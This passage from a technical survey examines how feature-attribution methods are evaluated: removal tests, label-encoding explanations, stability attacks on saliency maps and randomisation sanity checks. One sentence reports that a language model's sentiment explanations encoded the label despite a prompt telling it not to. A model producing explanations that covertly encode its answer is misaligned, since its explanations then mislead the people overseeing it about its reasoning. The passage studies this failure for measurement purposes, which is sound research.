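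The first term on the right is what the test should measure. The correction is the information about the class that the mask would add to the altered image. It is zero if the mask is visible in the image, as it usually is when every removed pixel has the same colour. In the example, left and right are equally likely, so the class carries one bit of information. The remaining pixels contribute 0 bits, the mask contributes 1 and the correction is 0, so the altered image still reveals the whole bit even though the object has been removed.

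To measure the leak on real attributions, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and eight variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. A second small network identified almost without error which pixels had been replaced with the mean colour, so the correction term was close to zero.

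Their remedy is a filler that hides the mask. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations depend on each other and must be solved together. Adding a little random noise then makes the averages harder to recognise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as effectively removing the mask's information, but Rong and colleagues claim only to reduce the leak.

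The new filler made the rankings depend less on the order in which pixels were removed. When the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four variants if the most important pixels were removed first, and best if the least important were removed first. With the new filler, it ranked best in both orders. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

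With the new filler, retraining also changed the rankings much less. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. When the least important pixels were removed first, it rose from 0.09 to 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result remove-and-debias, or ROAD. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

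ROAD tests the deployed model without retraining it, so no new classifier can switch to a duplicate feature or learn to classify images from the mask. The evidence for its accuracy is less direct, because it rests on agreement between removal orders. Two tests can agree because both have become more accurate or because they share an error. Rong and colleagues also note that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

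### An advantage for compact masks

Filling each hole from its neighbours works less well for compact masks, which leave few neighbours intact. A retrained classifier can also work around scattered holes more easily than compact ones. Song and colleagues measured this effect with two controls on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. One control replaced random single pixels, and the other a single random rectangle. With half of the image replaced, retrained classifiers reached 71.0% accuracy with the scattered pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle. With 90% replaced, they reached 62.0% and 5.3%.

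The rectangle contains no information about any model, but it would look like an excellent attribution on ROAR. The six versions of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad that Hooker and colleagues tried on Birdsnap brought accuracy down to between 5% and 16% at the same level. The comparison is rough because the data sets and training differ. Still, Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. A control with masks of similar shape could show how much of the two methods' lead comes from compactness, which a random ranking of single pixels cannot show.

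Song and colleagues also blurred existing attribution maps, either with a Gaussian filter or by giving each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Across three data sets, nine maps and three levels of removal, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the neighbourhood maximum did so in 74. On ROAD, the two filters improved the score in 78 and 76 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its attribution method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR and that smoothing the maps closed the gap.

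Song and colleagues point out that blurring cannot add information about the model, because the filter uses only the map. This follows from the data processing inequality. Blurring could still make a map more faithful, however. If a map contains accurate scores plus random noise, averaging neighbouring scores may bring each one closer to its correct value, just as smoothing can improve a noisy photograph without new information about the scene. Some of the improvements may therefore be genuine. The random rectangle is the stronger evidence, since it contains no noisy scores that smoothing could correct.

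### Explanations that encode the prediction

A mask can leak the class by accident, but a method that learns to select features may also learn to leak the class during training. L2X, for instance, trains two networks together. A selector receives the whole image and picks a few pixels, and a predictor receives only those pixels and predicts the class. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to pick a single pixel from each handwritten digit in MNIST. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time. The value of one pixel reveals very little about the digit, so the selector must have classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

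A smaller example shows how such a code can get a perfect score. Take images of three pixels. The first two are always black, and the third is white in class A and black in class B. An explanation selects the first pixel for images of class A and the second for images of class B, and the test replaces everything else with grey:

| Class | Original image | Selected pixel | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
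| A | black, black, white | first | black, grey, grey |
| B | black, black, black | second | grey, black, grey |

A new classifier trained on the remaining pixels is always right. Keeping one pixel at random would give 67% accuracy, so the explanation also beats a random control. But each of the two pixels it selects has the same value in every image, so those values cannot distinguish the classes.

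The leak raises accuracy, which improves the attribution method's score here because the researcher keeps the selected pixels and wants high accuracy. In ROAR, the researcher removes those pixels and wants low accuracy, so the same kind of leak makes the method look worse, as in the left-or-right example.

Jethani and colleagues prove that one selected feature is enough for such a code whenever the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. The leak can also be partial. In their artificial data, the sign of $x_{11}$ decides which of two groups of features determines the label. Selecting the right group reveals the sign, so the selector can omit $x_{11}$. On three such data sets, L2X selected $x_{11}$ for only 24% to 62% of the examples, although it matters for all of them.

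Jethani and colleagues' test for encoding, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on inputs from which each feature is missing with probability one half, regardless of the input. These random masks contain no information about the class, so the evaluator cannot learn a code. In the three-pixel example, its accuracy would be 50% with either selected pixel and 100% with the third. On MNIST, accuracy with the single pixels selected by L2X fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Accuracy with REAL-X, their own method, which also trains its predictor on random masks, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

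Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define encoding by a conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if the fact that it selected certain features predicts the label beyond what the values of those features predict. If $x_S$ stands for the selected values, this can be written as

$$P(C \mid x_S,\ S \text{ selected}) \neq P(C \mid x_S).$$

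In the three-pixel example, knowing that the second pixel is black leaves the probability of class B at one half, but also knowing that the explanation selected this pixel raises it to one.

Puli and colleagues prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X reliably ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. To see how EVAL-X can fail, suppose a model outputs the majority of three coin flips. Any one flip matches the majority 75% of the time, so an explanation that always selects the first flip scores 75%. An explanation that looks at the result and selects a flip on the winning side scores 100%. It scores higher because it selects values that point to the right answer, even though the evaluator hasn't learned to infer the answer from which flip was selected. The selected flip did contribute to the majority, so the explanation has some value, but its score exaggerates how much a single flip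 reveals.

Text offers many opportunities for this kind of selection. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words from film reviews by comparing how often each word occurs with each label. The procedure used the model's predicted label but no other information about the model. With only ten words per review, it scored 83.7% on EVAL-X, high enough to pass the benchmark's threshold without being suspected of using a code. To catch such cases, Puli and colleagues developed a score called STRIPE-X and proved that it ranks explanations that encode the label below those that don't. Using it, they found that a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment encoded the label even when the prompt told the model to avoid this.

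### Training models to accept missing features

Fine-tuning on randomly masked inputs is a milder remedy than training a new model. F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) fine-tunes the original model this way and then runs the removal test. As in EVAL-X, the masks do not depend on the attribution, so the model cannot learn a code from them. Unlike EVAL-X, F-Fidelity starts from the deployed model's weights, so much of what that model learned may survive.

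Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, while auditors need to know whether it is faithful to the model as deployed. The difference can matter when features are duplicated. If fine-tuning often hides $x_1$, a model that relied only on $x_1$ will gradually learn to use $x_2$ instead. Removing $x_1$ in the test then barely changes the output, so an attribution that was faithful to the original model looks wrong. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models on complete inputs would not expose the change, because $x_1 = x_2$ in those inputs.

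Basu and Chakraborty also estimate that fine-tuning takes hours for each configuration, while their own test takes minutes. But their test gives the unchanged model jumbled text. An auditor can either adapt the model to the altered inputs or test the deployed model despite its odd reactions to them, and both choices can distort the result.

The mismatch disappears if the deployed model learned to handle missing features during training, like the second set of BERT models that Hase and colleagues trained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the initial training of a large language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a mask token replaces a random share of the words. Its word attributions are leave-one-out scores with the mask token as the replacement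 value. The company reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Madsen and colleagues also build this kind of training into the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions for a chosen set of interventions, such as masking words:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within a chosen tolerance.
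- Validity: the model's training included such interventions or explicitly prepared it for them.

Validity is a sensible requirement for a test, but making it part of the definition of faithfulness has odd consequences. For the linear model $3a + b + 2c$, leave-one-out with a replacement value of zero exactly predicts the effect of removing any combination of features. If no zeros occurred in training, the scores would count as unfaithful even though they describe the model perfectly. Reporting agreement and validity separately would show whether the scores or the training is at fault.

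Training with random masks also prepares a model better for some removals than for others. Hiding a random half of a long negative review usually leaves several negative words in place, so the model gets little training on reviews whose negative words have all been removed based on an attribution.

Masked training also doesn't eliminate redundancy. A model trained this way on the duplicate features would use whichever one was available. Leave-one-out would then give each a score of zero, which is correct for single removals because the deployed model relies on the other one. But the scores also imply that removing both features changes nothing, which is false, so they fail the agreement condition if the chosen interventions include removing both.

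## Stability tests and changes in the model's reasoning

A stability test makes a barely noticeable change to the input and compares the attribution scores before and after. If the scores change a lot but the predicted label stays the same, the researcher concludes that the attribution method is fragile or unreliable. The test needs neither a removal operator nor a retrained model.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input:

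$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration. Lower values mean greater stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation valid at one point should stay roughly constant nearby. They found an almost indistinguishable copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff. The classifier gave the original a probability of 0.7308 and the copy 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were very different.

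Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the search for such copies into an attack, which alters the image and leaves the model alone:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x),\phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted label.}$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two sets of scores, and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. In one example, the attack moved the highest scores from a truck to the cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck. Random noise also disrupted the scores. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed each pixel value by +8 or −8 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods they tested.

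Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the attack to text in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. Their program, ExplainFooler, swaps words for near-synonyms, keeps the versions with the original label, and selects the one whose scores differ most from the original scores. One of its attacks turns "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". On SST-2, swapping up to 10% of the words reduced the average rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores to 0.65 for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. Choosing at random among the permitted versions reduced it to 0.80, so more than half of the drop occurred without selecting for the largest difference.

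### The same label for different reasons

All three tests depend on the prediction assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. A change in the scores shows that the method is unreliable only if the model's reasoning stayed the same, and an unchanged label is weak evidence of that. Ju and colleagues point out that on a task with two labels, even random reasoning would preserve the label half the time.

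A simple example shows how a correct attribution may have to change between similar inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs the larger of two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and predicts "positive" if the output exceeds 0.5. This is a graded version of logical OR, since a high value of either feature is enough for a positive prediction. The first feature determines the output at (0.81, 0.79), and the second determines it at (0.79, 0.81). The output is 0.81 at both points, so neither the label nor the confidence shows that the determining feature has changed.

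| Attribution | Scores at (0.81, 0.79) | Scores at (0.79, 0.81) | Change in scores ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.81, 0 | 0, 0.81 | 40.5 |
| Leave-one-out, replacement value 0 | 0.02, 0 | 0, 0.02 | 1 |
| Shapley value, replacement value 0 | 0.415, 0.395 | 0.395, 0.415 | 1 |
| Constant | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

The first four rows are all correct calculations on a fully known function. But the stability test ranks the gradient and Integrated Gradients far below the other two, and it ranks the constant attribution, which ignores the classifier, above all four. If stability is measured by rank correlation instead, the first four methods are all as unstable as possible, because the order of the two features reverses.

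*ExSum* (2022) gives a similar example, a decision tree that sends inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches at the first split. The two branches may use entirely different features, so a correct explanation should change between the two inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues also accept that their attacks do not show that the attribution methods are broken. Saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and they attribute the difference between the maps to the network's fragility.

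Their mathematical account supports this reading more strongly than they suggest. By their own measures, no attack could succeed on the saliency map of $g(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function, although they present it as the simplest model open to attack. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, whose components always have the same proportions, and they rescale the scores to add up to one before comparing them. An attack can succeed only if the relative influence of the features varies from input to input, as it does in the OR model.

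Stability may still matter to the person using an explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who chooses a biopsy site from the highlighted region of an image. If invisible noise can move that region, the doctor has reason not to rely on it, even if the maps with and without the noise both describe the model accurately. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether stability matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want an exact account of its behavior, including its reactions to noise, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs to know which features the model uses consistently. For this second purpose, stability is a requirement separate from faithfulness.

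### Stable attributions without information

Researchers also often make the opposite inference, from stability to faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers uncover faithful ones. A constant attribution is a counterexample because it is perfectly stable whether or not it is faithful, and real methods can come close to it by smoothing.

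The amount of noise in SmoothGrad controls the smoothing. In the OR model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives scores of 0.56 and 0.44 at (0.81, 0.79), so the scores change far less when the second feature starts to determine the output instead of the first. At (0.9, 0.1), where the first feature determines the output, the scores are almost exactly 1 and 0. With a standard deviation of 10, they are 0.52 and 0.48 even there. The method is then extremely stable because it hardly distinguishes between the features anywhere.

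*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a stability guarantee for SmoothGrad that follows the same pattern. The limit on how fast the attribution scores can change is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so a researcher can tighten the guarantee by adding more noise. Smoothing can still help, and Yeh and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments, that the right amount can improve both stability and infidelity. But a researcher cannot find that amount from a stability score alone, because the stability score keeps improving after the attribution scores have stopped being informative.

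*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) includes a stability test in its "Trust Score", a weighted average of robustness and fidelity. The test adds random noise to the input and compares the rescaled attribution scores before and after. It has no term for any change in the model. Some methods occasionally give every feature a score of zero, which makes rescaling impossible, so the framework first adds a tiny constant to each score. This turns an all-zero attribution into a uniform one. If the scores are also all zero for the noisy inputs, the method gets a perfect robustness score of 1, even though it assigned no importance to any feature.

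In practice, methods have also ranked differently on stability and accuracy. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP (a family of Shapley-based methods) and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple models whose internal calculations provide reference scores. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three but also the most accurate, as judged by two measures of similarity to the reference scores.

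### A classifier that shows which words it uses

Ju and colleagues wanted to show that a language model can change its reasoning while still predicting the same label. They needed to detect the change without an attribution method, because the reliability of such methods was in dispute. So they trained a model in two parts. A selector reads the whole sentence and picks about 20% of the words, and a classifier predicts the sentiment from those words alone. The model reached 85.6% accuracy on SST-2.

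They then adapted TextFooler, a program that normally swaps synonyms until a classifier changes its prediction. Their version kept the prediction fixed and searched for the sentence whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. They measured the overlap with F1, counting a synonym as the same word. They also ran the attack on MNLI, a sentence-pair task with two test sets, using a model that selected 40% of the words.

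| Measure | 10% of words swapped | 20% of words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on SST-2 (F1) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Overlap on MNLI, two test sets (F1) | 0.43 and 0.52 | 0.37 and 0.43 |
| SST-2 sentences with an attacked version that shares no selected word | 31.8% | 50.5% |

Because the search minimised the overlap, these figures show that low overlap can occur, but not how often it does. Ju and colleagues report no control with random swaps, so the effect of an ordinary change of wording is unknown. The model also selects only about two words in a ten-word sentence, so changing both is enough to remove all overlap.

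A different selection does not prove different reasoning either. The selector receives the entire sentence and trains together with the classifier, so it could learn a code like the one Jethani and colleagues found in L2X. Suppose it detects "tedious" in the original and "exasperating" in the attacked version, and signals "negative" by passing "film" to the classifier in one case and "sometimes" in the other. The selected words would differ although the evidence was the same. Ju and colleagues treat similar selections as necessary, though not sufficient, for similar reasoning, but they are not necessary if the selector uses a code.

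The OR model shows that a model can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. We cannot tell from this experiment whether that explains the results of Sinha and colleagues, because they attacked ordinary classifiers that use every word in the sentence.

### Robust models and confident predictions

Ju and colleagues propose using robust target models and excluding low-confidence predictions. Sinha and colleagues had already published results relevant to both remedies. One of their models was a version of BERT trained on attacked sentences. The table gives this model's results on SST-2, with Integrated Gradients as the attribution method.

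| Model | Average confidence after four swaps | Rank correlation, attack on up to 10% of words | Rank correlation, random choice of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Adversarially trained BERT | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The adversarially trained model had the least stable scores. The gap was wider on AG News, where its correlation under attack was 0.38, against 0.81 for DistilBERT. Sinha and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary BERT, so the lower stability may come from another difference between the models. But the results give no evidence that adversarial training stabilises attributions. This training teaches a model to keep the right label when words change, and the model may do so by drawing on different words, whereas the proposal assumes that its reasoning is protected too.

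Smoother models are a more promising choice. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that several methods, including SHAP and RISE, have a minimum level of stability that depends on how smooth the model is. However, a method's good score on a smooth model may be due mostly to the model.

Excluding uncertain predictions would remove some misleading cases. In the attack on "a sometimes tedious film", the classifier's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after three swaps, so its reasoning had probably changed. But most of the shift in the scores came after the first swap, when confidence was still 0.97. Sinha and colleagues measured how far the scores' centre of gravity moved along the sentence, and found that it had moved by 0.82 word positions after the first swap and 0.95 after the third.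 RoBERTa's average confidence didn't fall at all, so a confidence threshold would exclude few of its predictions. Confidence also cannot show whether the scores shifted because of the method or because of the model, as the OR model's identical outputs demonstrate.

### Dividing by the change inside the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behaviour differs. Their relative representation stability compares the change in the scores with the change in the network's internal state:

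$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)} \right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min} \right)}.$$

Here $h$ gives the values in one layer of the network, and $x'$ ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same label. The divisions inside the norms are element by element, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. A large change in the scores counts for less if $h$ has also changed a lot. A second version divides by the change in the network's raw output, for cases where the researcher has no access to the model's internal values.

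The stability tests covered six attribution methods and a random control, on data about bank customers, criminal defendants and incomes. They used 100 test cases per data set and 50 altered copies of each case. SmoothGrad was the most stable method, by an average of 12.7%.

The metric works only if distance in the chosen layer reflects a difference in reasoning. In these experiments, the network had a single hidden layer, and $h$ was each unit's value before the activation function set negative values to zero. A change from 0.02 to −0.02 turns a unit off, and a change from 0.02 to 0.06 leaves it on, but both count as a change of 200%. The metric therefore cannot reliably detect when a network reaches the same label by activating different units, which is what Agarwal and colleagues introduced it to do.

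Using percentage changes in the numerator also causes problems. A score that moves from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as much as one that moves from 0.3 to 0.9, so a method that correctly gives irrelevant features scores near zero can look very unstable. A constant attribution still gets a perfect result, whatever the denominator, because its scores never change. This makes SmoothGrad's win hard to interpret, since the smoothing may have removed meaningless noise or hidden real changes in the network.

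### Inputs with similar outputs

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests confuse the attribution method's robustness with the network's. They count two images as similar only if the network gives the predicted class nearly the same logit, the raw score it later converts into a probability. For each image, they train a generator on about 1,500 copies of it to produce similar images, then average the distance between the attributions.

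Kiourti and colleagues set a loose limit of 5 on the logit gap, explaining that a large limit admits any similar image that does not change the label. If the other logits stay the same, lowering a class's logit by 5 reduces its probability from 0.999 to 0.87. As printed, the training objective pushes the gap up towards 5 and does not penalise larger gaps, although they report that the generated images stayed within the limit. In practice, the test may be only slightly stricter than requiring the same label. A tighter limit would not solve the underlying problem, since the two points in the OR model have exactly the same output.

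As evidence for their metric, Kiourti and colleagues compare well-trained networks with networks that they stopped training early. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity metric ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the other, but the new metric ranked the methods in the same order on both. They infer that the new metric measures the methods independently of the network. However, the metric, as defined, uses the absolute distance between attributions, so dividing all of a method's attribution scores by ten would make it look ten times as robust. The ranking could therefore have stayed the same only because some methods produce smaller scores than others on every network.

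SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input showed the reverse pattern. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether robustness and fidelity trade off. Their fidelity metric replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of those pixels' scores. This metric suits methods whose scores represent whole contributions, but SmoothGrad's scores are rates of change, so the mismatch may explain part of the apparent trade-off.

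### Repeated runs on one input

If neither the input nor the model changes, any variation in the scores must come from the method. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP use random numbers, so they can give different scores each time. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on the same input and compared the distributions of scores for different features. If the distributions for the top $k$ features overlap by less than a chosen amount, the order of those features is reliable, and the largest such $k$ is the method's stability for that input.

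The test covered 50 inputs from each of four tabular data sets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every input in two of the data sets, and for 74% and 96% of the inputs in the other two. On the first two, SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run.

This design removes the assumption about equal reasoning, but it answers a narrower question. Plain gradients contain no randomness, so they give the same scores every time. A method that always ranked the columns of a table from left to right, with fixed and different scores, would also be perfectly stable. Accurate scores can also lower $k$, because a method should give similar scores to two features that contribute almost equally to a prediction. Conti and colleagues found this effect in artificial data, where $k$ fell as they packed more features into the same range of true importance.

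Repeated runs could also improve the older tests. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave quite different scores for neighbouring inputs to a neural network, but some of that variation may have been sampling noise, which would have appeared even if the input had stayed the same. Running each method many times on both inputs and comparing the average scores would remove most of this noise. The remaining difference could still reflect a real change in the model's reasoning between the two inputs.

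## Tests that randomise or replace the model

In a randomisation test, the researcher keeps the input and replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. Unlike in a stability test, the scores should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) explains the purpose by comparison with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Its outline of a bird in a photograph may look like a good explanation of why a classifier recognised the bird, but the program never uses the classifier, so its output would be the same for a network that had learned nothing.

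Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they reset the layer nearest the output, computed a new map, reset the next layer as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. They did this block by block on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which took 17 steps. In the independent version, they reset one layer and left the rest unchanged. In a related test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

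They compared pairs of maps using the rank correlation of the scores, with and without their signs, and two measures designed for images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and shared pattern of two images patch by patch. The other measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and GradCAM passed. GradCAM produces a coarse map by weighting the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Both methods' maps hardly changed, even after Adebayo and colleagues had reset every layer. One network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided backpropagation map looked almost identical with trained and random weights, so the map could not show what the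 network had learned about bones.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, which does not change when the weights do. Two linear models of a four-pixel image show the effect:

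| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Trained weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Trained weight × pixel value | 0 | 0 | 15 | −4 |
| Random weight | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Random weight × pixel value | 0 | 0 | −10 | 1 |

The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of −1 with their signs and 1 without them. Dropping the signs therefore hides the difference between the sets and makes the method seem to ignore the weights. Both sets are exactly right for their models, because a black pixel contributes nothing to either model and the bright third pixel contributes most to both.

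Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure. The GradCAM maps for Inception v3 changed about as little, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing, and they describe their work as a step towards better evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

### The choice of task

An unchanged map counts against a method only if the trained and random networks should have different maps. Adebayo and colleagues themselves give a reason to expect some similarity. They analyse a network with a single convolutional layer that applies a 3-by-3 filter across the image and adds up the outputs of the units that switch on. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding units are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the map even when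 the filter is random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ordinary tasks hide the influence of training on saliency maps. In MNIST, the handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture. A trained network relies on it, and a random network may also respond most strongly to it, so similar maps could be correct for both. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show one object in the middle.

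Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which training should make a visible difference. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether the half was missing. This network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network, even for complete digits. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

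They also placed pairs of ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by only one of the two objects. For a network with 77% accuracy on this task, both methods marked only the espresso. For a random network, the methods marked both objects.

These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the learned weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient. However, they compare example maps by eye, which cannot show that the two methods respond equally strongly. The original failure still matters to a developer debugging an ImageNet classifier with ordinary photographs. If a map looks the same for the classifier and for a random network, it will not help the developer find the fault, however well the method works on half-deleted digits.

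Yona and Greenfeld are probably using the wrong term when they call the task a confounder. A confounder influences which treatment each case receives, but here the researcher applies both the trained and the random network to the same image. The task determines how large a difference there is to find.

### Structure that survives a partial reset

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation do badly when researchers randomise layers from the top down and compare maps by SSIM. Binder and colleagues also ran a perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred patches. In this test, the same methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated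 Gradients.

The conflict does not show which test is wrong. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings depend heavily on the replacement rule, so a different rule might have produced a different order. Binder and colleagues accept that their perturbation test is imperfect, but they give two reasons to distrust the randomisation test for ranking methods.

The first is that a top-down reset leaves the lower layers intact. If $\phi$ stands for those layers and $g$ for the random ones above them, the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. When $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the network cannot respond to it, whatever the weights in $g$. An accurate attribution must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the reset. Binder and colleagues illustrate this by randomising everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16. Both before and after randomisation, faces, hats and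 the outline of a fish stood out in the maps, while the surface of a lake and some grass stayed unmarked.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove this for units whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. If an activation of 10 makes a positive contribution to the next unit, an activation of 1 has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. The strong activation's advantage shrinks when weak activations are numerous. With 100 weak activations for each strong one, the chance that their combined contribution is larger rises to 25%.

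Networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, preserve even more when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the raw scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. An attribution map that changed completely would therefore misrepresent the network, which had changed only in part.

This defence works only if some layers keep their trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when all the layers were randomised. Defending the method against that result requires an argument based on the architecture or the task, like Yona and Greenfeld's.

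### Noise that resembles sensitivity

The second reason concerns the similarity measures. SSIM multiplies two factors, one for the averages of the two patches and one for their patterns:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and SSIM is close to zero, which researchers read as the best possible result. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random ones as a calibration, all four similarity measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

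Even an edge detector could pass with enough noise. If it adds fresh random noise to every map, with nine times the variance of the edges, the correlation between its maps for the trained and random networks falls from 1 to about 0.1, although it uses neither network. The gradients of deep networks also behave much like noise, as Binder and colleagues point out, so this effect may partly explain the gradient's good results. They conclude that the similarity score can support a yes-or-no judgment about whether randomisation affects a method, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

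### Two attempts at repair

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues evaluate two modified tests that they first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The "smooth" version averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and resets the layers from the bottom up.

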